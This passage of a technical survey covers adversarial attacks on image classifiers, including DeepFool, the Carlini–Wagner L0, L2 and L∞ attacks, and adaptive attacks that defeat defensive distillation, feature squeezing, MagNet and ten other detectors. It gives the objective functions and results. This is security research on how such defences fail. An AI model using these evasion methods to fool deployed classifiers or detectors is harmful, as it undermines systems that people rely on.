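DeepFool, another attack from the same period, looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces any wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the fact that a linear classifier's boundaries are flat, so the exact distance to each one follows from a formula. If the correct class has logit z_y, the distance to the boundary with class k is

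|z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖₂

For example, if class A trails by 2 logits and the difference between the gradients has length 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. If class B trails by only 1 logit but the difference has length 1, its boundary is 1 away, so A is closer. A neural network isn't linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear near the current image, steps straight to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image has crossed the boundary.

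On one MNIST network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 20% of the length of the image vector, compared with 25% for L-BFGS and 100% for FGSM. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds. When Carlini and Wagner tried the existing attacks on distilled networks, all of them failed, including DeepFool.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

During training at temperature T, the softmax divides every logit by T. The network can cancel this by learning logits T times larger, and training pushes it to do so because its outputs must still match the labels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the effect on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1 after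 training, the softmax no longer scales down these enlarged logits.

Suppose there are only two classes and the correct one leads by 5 logits. The other class has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067, and the cross-entropy changes by about the same amount for each unit of change in the gap. An attack can still use a gradient of this size. If the lead is 500, both numbers become 1/(1 + e⁵⁰⁰), or about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't change the image, and L-BFGS gets no direction from the loss.

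JSMA fails for the same reason when it uses the softmax probabilities, as it did in the distillation experiments. Its original version avoids the vanishing gradient by using the logits, but it treats a change in any logit as equally important. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit from −100 to −85, β is positive and JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the unlikely class's probability is still practically zero. The attack works despite this on ordinary networks, but distillation magnifies such irrelevant changes by a factor of about T.

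An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the logits by T again before computing it. With T = 100, a gap of 500 between logits becomes 5, which is small enough to give a usable gradient. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the rescaling doesn't change any label, and an adversarial example for the rescaled network is also adversarial for the original network. For the same reason, resetting the temperature had changed the gradients without moving the decision boundaries.

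In a short paper in July 2016, Carlini and Wagner modified JSMA to use the rescaled probabilities and replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β. These changes let them pick one pixel at a time. On MNIST networks distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warned that the comparison was unfair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. They advised anyone who sees an attack fail on a new defence to find out why, because the cause may be superficial.

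### Building the L2 attack

A repaired JSMA was enough to break the defence, but it was still a greedy method with no claim to find small perturbations. For their second paper, Carlini and Wagner went back to the minimisation problem behind L-BFGS and tested each choice in it separately. For an image x and a target label t, they wrote the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

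The function f must be zero or less when the classifier outputs t and positive otherwise. Many functions meet that condition, and the paper compared seven. In the table, F stands for the softmax probabilities and Z for the logits. Softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) is a smooth version of max(a, 0).

| Objective | Formula as printed | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 − cross-entropy | probabilities |
| f₂ | max(largest other Fᵢ − Fₜ, 0) | probabilities |
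| f₃ | softplus(largest other Fᵢ − Fₜ) − log 2 | probabilities |
| f₄ | max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | probabilities |
| f₅ | −log(2Fₜ − 2) | probabilities |
| f₆ | max(largest other Zᵢ − Zₜ, 0) | logits |
| f₇ | softplus(largest other Zᵢ − Zₜ) − log 2 | logits |

Two of these formulas seem to contain errors. One takes the logarithm of 2Fₜ − 2, which is never positive because no probability exceeds 1; −log(2Fₜ) would work. The other, f₁, uses the cross-entropy for the target label, but its sign makes sense only with the cross-entropy for the correct label.

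The best objective was f₆, and the worst were f₁ and f₄. The difference comes from the constant c, which sets the weight of the label objective relative to the distance. Carlini and Wagner examined the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost steadily along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. Moving away from the original image lowers the total loss only if c is larger than one divided by the gradient of f. The average gradient of f₁ was 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. An attack with f₁ therefore needs a c of about a million to leave the original image, but only about 2 near the adversarial example.

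Because c is fixed for the whole run, the label term soon outweighs almost everything else in the objective, and the attack finds a larger perturbation than necessary. The average c for f₄ was about a million. f₆ depends directly on the logits, so its gradient varies much less and a single value of c can suit the whole search.

The final version of the objective adds one parameter, κ (kappa):

f(x′) = max(largest other Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

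If the logits are 5, 3 and 0 and the target is the second class, f is 5 − 3 = 2. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target's logit equals the largest of the others, and after that the attack only shrinks the perturbation. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 higher than any other, so the classifier misclassifies the input with high confidence. The main experiments used κ = 0.

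Image values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step, as PGD does, can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because the image is no longer where the optimiser left it. Another option is to clip inside the objective, but a value that has gone far above 1 then has a zero gradient and may never come back. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems by optimising a new variable w, with one entry for each image value:

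x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the image value always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives 0.5, a w of 1.1 gives about 0.9, and a w of 3 gives about 0.998. The L2 attack then looks for the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

The attack uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. Adam usually came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps, though the attack runs for 10,000.

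Because c multiplies f here rather than the distance, the attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target label. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

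Gradient descent can still stop at a poor local minimum, so the attack also starts from several random points around the original image, none farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

Last, the attack rounds each value to one that an image file can store. If the network then no longer gives the target label, a further search, which never failed, changes one value at a time until it does. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which hardly affects FGSM with a budget of 0.1 but does matter when the whole perturbation changes each value by only one or two brightness levels.

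### The L0 and L∞ attacks

The L0 distance is a count, so it has no gradient to follow. The L0 attack instead uses the L2 attack repeatedly to find out which pixels it can do without:

1. Allow changes to every pixel and run the L2 attack.
2. For each pixel, multiply the change by the gradient of f, which estimates how much that pixel contributed to the new label.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and never change it again.
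4. Run the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Repeat from the second step until the L2 attack fails, then keep the last success.

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds more, and it can't undo a bad early choice, whereas the L0 attack always starts from a complete solution and removes the changes that contribute least. Freezing the pixels that had changed least, instead of using the estimate in the second step, led to L0 distances 1.5 times as high.

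L∞ causes a different problem because only the largest change counts, so the gradient of the distance is zero for every other value. Suppose two values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces the first change but not the second, which may rise to 0.51. The next step then reduces the second change while the first may rise again, and the search can alternate like this without making progress.

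Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, changes of 0.50 and 0.49 both exceed the threshold, so the penalty pushes both down. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth each time the attack gets all the changes below it. The search ends when the attack can no longer do so. Both the L0 and the L∞ attack start with a very small c and double it until they succeed.

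### How the attacks compared on ordinary networks

On undefended networks, the new attacks succeeded for every target label tested. On MNIST with a random target, the L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels, while the better of two JSMA versions changed 45. With the easiest target, the L2 attack needed an average distance of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. JSMA could not run on ImageNet images because they have too many pixel pairs.

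The gain was smaller under L∞. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the new attack needed 0.013 and iterative gradient sign, the many-step version of FGSM, needed 0.014. Carlini and Wagner wrote that their attacks found closer adversarial examples in every case, but in their results for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign needed 0.0078 and their attack 0.0092. They also reported that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each value, a step of 1/255, or about 0.004. Their averages match that figure for untargeted attacks, but random targets took 0.006, or about one and a half brightness levels.

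*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) later compared the untargeted L2 attack, at its default settings, with DeepFool. The Carlini–Wagner attack found smaller perturbations on MNIST, but DeepFool did better on CIFAR-10 and on all three ImageNet networks. On one of them, VGG-19, the typical Carlini–Wagner perturbation was about 1.7 times as long. The attack also needed far more computation. On another ImageNet network, it ran the classifier 16,000 times per image and computed as many gradients, while DeepFool needed 7 runs and 37 gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack's main advantage is its reliability, which earlier attacks lacked against distilled networks.

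### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with the original network designs and T = 100. All three attacks again succeeded on 100% of the images. The table gives the average distance for random target labels.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
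| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the L2 distance rose by a quarter, but it understates the change on CIFAR-10, where it rose by about 80% and the L∞ distance by nearly as much. The distilled CIFAR-10 network was still far from secure, since an L2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by less than three brightness levels out of 255.

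The original evidence had seemed especially convincing because the protection grew steadily with temperature. When Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, JSMA's success rate fell as before. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by their L2 attack did not increase with temperature (the correlation was −0.05).

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, offers an independent check because it uses only the predicted label, without gradients, logits or probabilities. Inflated logits therefore can't affect it. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, then repeatedly takes a random step sideways and a small step towards the original image. It keeps the steps that leave the label wrong, and so gradually closes in on the original.

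The median L2 distance for this attack on MNIST was about 1.68 for an ordinary network and 1.81 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 the figures were about 0.13 and 0.20. These are smaller than the CIFAR-10 distances in the table partly because any wrong label counted as a success for this attack. The results from both methods suggest that distillation made little difference on MNIST and gave a modest but real improvement on CIFAR-10.

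### Transfer from undefended networks

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by computing adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relying on them to transfer to the distilled one. The smallest perturbations seldom transfer. A larger κ helps because it pushes the image deeper into the target class, though it usually requires a larger perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The transfer rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. They recommended testing any new defence for transfer, as well as attacking it directly with a strong method. If high-confidence examples from an undefended network still fool the defended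 one, the defence has failed, even if it blocks every gradient.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), whose first author was again Papernot, found much the same with a weaker attack and less access. The attacker could only query the distilled network for labels, which were then used to train an ordinary substitute network. FGSM did badly when run directly on distilled MNIST networks, but FGSM examples made on the substitute fooled those networks at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100). The paper suggested that distillation shrinks the gradients close to the training images, while the substitute still has the gradients that FGSM needs.

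If inflated logits are the whole explanation, dividing them by T should also make FGSM work when the attacker runs it directly on a distilled network. Carlini and Wagner wrote that it does not, and that they could not explain why. The evidence they cited is thin: a 2016 note in which Papernot and McDaniel show that FGSM fails on distilled networks but never mention dividing the logits. Even so, the substitute experiment shows that distilled networks have no general resistance to perturbations of the kind FGSM makes.

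### A revised version of the defence

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that both transfer and optimisation attacks could defeat the original method, and attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network processes each training image about 20 times while randomly switching off some of its units, and the spread of the resulting logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an additional "outlier" class. Each training label divides the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more for the outlier class when the first network's uncertainty was higher. At the setting they used, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class.

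The defence succeeds if the network gives an adversarial example either its original label or the outlier label. Papernot and McDaniel tested it only on MNIST, where clean accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%. The defence succeeded on a large share of FGSM and JSMA examples with L2 distances below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work still succeeded at some settings of κ, between 2 and 2.5. Attacks from substitute networks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that the new defence masks its gradients less than the old one. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary, and all three attacks were existing methods, not designed for the new defence.

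## Feature squeezing, MagNet and other filters and detectors

The revised version of defensive distillation had an outlier class, which let the network reject an image instead of labelling it. Rejection was the main aim of several defences published in 2016 and 2017. A detector rejects images that seem adversarial and lets the classifier label the rest. Many researchers expected detection to be easier than correct classification, because a detector doesn't have to identify the right label. A filter alters every image before classification to try to remove any perturbation, a step also called purification.

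### How feature squeezing works

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the extra detail gives attackers more perturbations to choose from. Their detector removes some of this detail with three kinds of filter, called squeezers, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

Bit-depth reduction rounds every value to a coarser scale. To reduce an image to i bits, it multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 3 bits, a value of 0.40 becomes 2.8, rounds to 3 and ends up as 3/7, about 0.43. If an attacker has raised the value to 0.43, the result is the same, so the perturbation disappears. With 1 bit, every value becomes black or white. MNIST digits are nearly black and white already, so this lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

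Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, usually 2 by 2 pixels. When the window has two middle values, the filter takes the larger, so four pixels with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 give 0.2, and the isolated bright pixel disappears. This helps against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels too much for rounding to undo.

Non-local means takes a small patch of the image, searches a larger area for similar patches and replaces the original with a weighted average of them. Noise tends to cancel out in the average, while real edges remain. Xu and colleagues used it only on colour images, because MNIST digits have too few similar patches.

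The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version. For each squeezed version, it adds up the absolute differences between that version's class probabilities and the original's, which gives an L1 distance between 0 and 2. The largest distance is the image's score, and the detector rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The table shows three invented pictures of a cat, with probabilities for cat, dog and frog.

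| Image | Original | After rounding | After smoothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary adversarial example | 0.04, 0.94, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.66, 0.04 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 1.64 |
| Adversarial example that survives squeezing | 0.06, 0.91, 0.03 | 0.12, 0.84, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.22 |

For the second image, smoothing changes the probabilities by 0.81, 0.82 and 0.01, which add up to 1.64. With a threshold of 1.14, the detector rejects this image and accepts the other two. An attacker needs the classifier to make the same mistake before and after squeezing, as it does on the third image.

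Xu and colleagues set the detector's threshold using only unaltered images, aiming for a false-positive rate below 5%. They then tested the detector against eleven attacks that did not take it into account, using 100 images per attack for each dataset.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful adversarial examples detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
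| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The thresholds differ so much because squeezing hardly affects predictions on MNIST but often changes them on colour images. A threshold of 1.14 is very lenient. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat", and a probability of 1 for "cat" after squeezing, the score is only 1.10 and the image passes.

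Detection rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 55% of those from the basic iterative method and 21% of those from FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspected that it missed more examples from the cruder attacks because their perturbations were larger. The detection rate also depended heavily on the false-positive rate they allowed. When they lowered the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, the detector caught 61.88% of successful adversarial examples.

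### Attacks on feature squeezing

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on an earlier version of the feature squeezing detector. A short note on that version by its inventors, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), had reported detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

He et al. first attacked each squeezer separately, using the Carlini–Wagner L2 method. For median smoothing, they treated the filter as part of the network and computed gradients through both. Rounding was harder to attack because a tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. They therefore ran the search on the network without rounding and checked after each step whether the rounded image was misclassified. They repeated this from several random starting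 points and kept the successful adversarial image closest to the original.

They attacked the combined detector by following gradients from two copies of the classifier, one given the original image and one given the smoothed version. They used the rounded version only to compute the score, and kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold then recommended for MNIST. The table shows the average L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

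| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing alone (3 by 3 on MNIST, 2 by 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The attacks succeeded on every image in all these tests. Median smoothing alone offered no protection. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples that passed the combined detector had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for unaltered images, so a stricter threshold would not have helped.

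On CIFAR-10, the attack on rounding alone probably missed closer adversarial examples. The combined detector was easier to beat, yet an image that passes it will nearly always stay misclassified after rounding. The evidence against feature squeezing is weaker on MNIST, where He and colleagues called the distortion of 4.76 very small, although it is more than three times the distance needed without a defence.

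Xu and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper by running the attack on their own MNIST classifier with the much stricter threshold of 0.0029. It succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label counted, 44% when the target was the next digit and 24% when the target was the least likely digit. They also objected that the attack had no limit on distortion and often produced unrecognizable digits. When they clipped the perturbations to an L∞ distance of 0.3, untargeted success fell to 1% and targeted success to zero.

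The clipping test is weak evidence of robustness because the attack searched for a small L2 distance and its result was clipped afterwards, whereas a proper test would have searched within the L∞ budget of 0.3. Xu and colleagues also ran these tests only on MNIST, because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack software.

Xu and colleagues proposed making the squeezers unpredictable as a countermeasure. When they chose the cutoff between black and white at random around 0.5, the three success rates fell to about 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised them to about 47%, 35% and 29%, with still larger perturbations. Xu and colleagues conceded that feature squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation", but maintained that it makes the attacker's task considerably harder.

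Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the final version without using the squeezers in their attack. They raised κ, the Carlini–Wagner setting for how confidently the classifier must give the wrong answer, above the value of 10 used in the original tests. A more confident mistake is more likely to survive squeezing, so that the predictions before and after squeezing agree. They also tried EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective and so concentrates the perturbation in fewer values. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset, with the same classifiers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues.

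| Dataset | κ | Carlini–Wagner success | Average L2 | EAD success | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

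The many-step version of FGSM also succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, at an average L∞ distance of 0.07, or about 18/255. On MNIST it needed 0.90, which visibly ruined the digits. These results show that the reported detection rates held only for weak attack settings. They do not settle how well feature squeezing would work on MNIST within an L∞ budget of 0.3, because every MNIST attack in the paper had an average distance well above that.

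### How MagNet works

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the fixed squeezers with filters learned from data. Meng and Chen assumed that natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. An adversarial example far from this region should be easy to detect and reject. One close to it may go undetected, but a small correction might move it back to where the classifier works properly.

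The correction comes from an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into an internal representation and then tries to rebuild the image from it. Meng and Chen trained their autoencoders only on ordinary images, with some added random noise for CIFAR-10. An autoencoder should reproduce a normal image well and an unusual one badly. MagNet uses this in three ways:

1. One type of detector measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between an image x and its reconstruction AE(x). It rejects the image if the error is too large.
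2. Another type compares the classifier's probabilities for x and for AE(x), much as feature squeezing does.
3. If no detector objects, a component called the reformer passes AE(x) to the classifier in place of x.

To compare the two sets of probabilities P and Q, MagNet uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q, this is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

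The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two predictions is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. MagNet first divides the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40, because two nearly certain predictions of the same class would otherwise look almost identical.

Meng and Chen counted a response to an adversarial example as correct if MagNet either rejected the image or gave it the right label. They first tested MagNet on examples crafted against the classifier alone. On MNIST, MagNet responded correctly to more than 99% of the examples from nine of the ten attacks, and to 92.0% from the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy against the three Carlini–Wagner attacks was 93.7% for L2, 83.0% for L∞ and 77.5% for L0. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

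The reformer and the detectors were most effective at different values of κ. The reformer usually removed the small perturbations produced at low κ, while those produced at high κ were too large for it to remove but easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower at intermediate values, where neither component was most effective, but stayed above 80%.

Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors with their own feature-squeezing detector at equal false-positive rates. On MNIST, MagNet detected 95.61% of successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing detected 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, MagNet detected 50.46% and feature squeezing 61.88%.

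### MagNet's threat model and its defeat

Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet was robust only against what they called a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier completely and knows the structure, training data and training procedure of the autoencoders, but not their weights. In their own white-box test, which let the Carlini–Wagner attack use the reformer's weights, every adversarial example fooled the defence.

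To keep the weights unpredictable, MagNet chose one of eight autoencoders at random for each test. The eight were trained together, with a loss term that rewarded each one for differing from the group's average output. Accuracy was practically zero when the attacker had used the same autoencoder as MagNet, and between 90% and 94% when MagNet had chosen a different one. With a random choice, it was about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

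This test assumed an attacker who prepared for only one autoencoder. The paper noted that a determined attacker would have to fool the whole collection at once, but did not try such an attack. It also left the detectors out of the test because the standard Carlini–Wagner attack could not handle several networks that made separate decisions.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did both. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for perturbations that worked on all 32. With Rⱼ for their reformers, Dⱼ for their detectors, τⱼ for the detection thresholds and t for the target label, the attack was to

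minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max(largest other Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −κ) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The first sum is the usual Carlini–Wagner loss, applied to the classifier's logits after each reformer. The second is positive whenever a detector's output exceeds its threshold. The attack searches for c and d at the same time. Carlini and Wagner made their practice detectors strict enough to reject 1% of normal images, while the real ones rejected 0.1%. An image that passed the practice detectors was therefore more likely to pass the real ones. They set κ to 1 for the same reason.

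They tried this on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a random target label for each.

| Dataset | Defence | Success | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet raised the distance needed for a successful attack by 37% on MNIST and by half on CIFAR-10. A distance of 0.45, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about two brightness levels out of 255.

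The attack stayed within the grey-box threat model because it never used the weights of the defender's autoencoders. An adversarial example that fools 32 autoencoders usually fools the next one too, although an example made for only one rarely fools another, as Meng and Chen had assumed. Choosing among autoencoders at random gives little protection if they share the same weakness.

Attackers could evade MagNet without even grey-box knowledge. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial examples on the undefended classifier, without using any knowledge of MagNet. By keeping the L1 distance small instead of the L2 distance, they easily evaded MagNet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. MagNet had resisted high-confidence L2 examples in the same setting, so its success there depended on which distance the attacker used.

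Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a filter trained to turn adversarial examples back into natural-looking images. They included the filter when computing gradients and otherwise left their attack unchanged. It succeeded every time, at average L2 distances of 2.17 on MNIST and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.04 and 0.43 without the filter. The filter's output was farther from the original image than the adversarial example was, so the attack had made the filter amplify the perturbation. PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and, later, diffusion purification also use a model of natural images to clean the input.

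### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

A few months before the attack on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had examined ten detectors from seven papers. They tested them against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks the bare classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its weights.
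- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data.

The zero-knowledge test is the easiest for a defence to pass, and a detector that fails it needs no further testing. Carlini and Wagner ran the limited-knowledge test only where the zero-knowledge attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had worked. They trained a similar detector on other data, attacked it and checked whether the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the original detector.

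Three of the ten detectors are trained to recognise adversarial examples, using a second neural network or an extra class. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least variable. Two compare the statistics of images, and the last two look for predictions that change when the defender blurs the image or randomly switches off parts of the network. The last column of the table gives the average L2 distance that a perfect-knowledge attacker needed, without and with the defence.

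| Detector | Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | Detects 98.5% (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that sees the image | Detects 98% (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Separate network that sees inner layers | Detects 81%, with 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Fails if the attack leaves the later components alone |
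| Classifier limited to the first PCA components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network (MNIST) |
| PCA of inner layers | Detects 62%, with 37% false positives (MNIST) | Not needed |
| Test for differences between two sets of images | Fails on both datasets | Not needed |
| Density of similar training images | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
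| Random switching-off of units (dropout) | Detects 75% (MNIST) and 95% (CIFAR-10) | 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST); about five times as far, to 1.1 (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring with a 3 by 3 average | Stops 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

The general method for a perfect-knowledge attack is to make evading the detector part of the attacker's loss. For a detector that is itself a network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. Let D(x) be positive when the detector considers x adversarial and negative otherwise, and let Z be the classifier's logits for N classes. The merged function G keeps those logits and adds one more:

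G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · (largest Z(x)ᵢ), with n = N

Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 0. If D is 0.2, the additional logit is 1.2 × 5 = 6, which is the largest, so G labels the image "adversarial". If D is −0.2, the additional logit is 4, which is less than 5, so G still outputs the first class. The attacker runs the standard Carlini–Wagner attack on G with one of the ordinary classes as the target, and any solution is misclassified and passes the detector.

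This formula was chosen so that G changes roughly in proportion to the logits and a single constant c can suit the whole search, as in the attack on distillation.

Carlini and Wagner needed a different loss to evade the density detector, which measures how close an image's values in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label. They added a penalty that falls to zero once the image's density is higher than that of half the training images. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, then used the new loss to change it until the detector accepted it.

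The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It runs the network about 30 times with different units switched off and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. The first attack, which used a merged function like G, still left 60% of the adversarial examples detectable, because the detector measures variation in probabilities rather than logits and so no single c worked. Carlini and Wagner then fixed a set of random versions of the network and averaged their losses, so that the perturbation had to produce the target label in all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. They called the required distortion the largest for any of the ten defences, although their MNIST figure for the density detector was slightly higher.

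Carlini and Wagner did not consider the dropout detector completely broken. Fooling a random network is much the same problem as fooling an unknown one, so full knowledge of the weights helped the attacker much less. On CIFAR-10, however, the perturbations were still invisible.

Some detectors had seemed to work because of peculiarities of the data. In MNIST, the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero, and attacks often make them slightly brighter. The PCA detector relied on this difference, which has no equivalent in CIFAR-10 and which an attacker can avoid by leaving those pixels unchanged. The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the time the adversarial example looked more typical of its class than the original image did.

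Attackers with limited knowledge of the defence often succeeded too. When Carlini and Wagner created adversarial examples on one network with the extra class and tested them on another, 98% transferred, at an average distance of 5.3. Transfer between two undefended networks required an average distance of 5.1, which is almost as large. Against the dropout detector on MNIST, 90% transferred, or 98% when the perturbations were 15% larger. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers proposing new detectors to test them against adaptive attacks, use datasets beyond MNIST and report how many normal images the detector rejects.

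### Combining weak detectors

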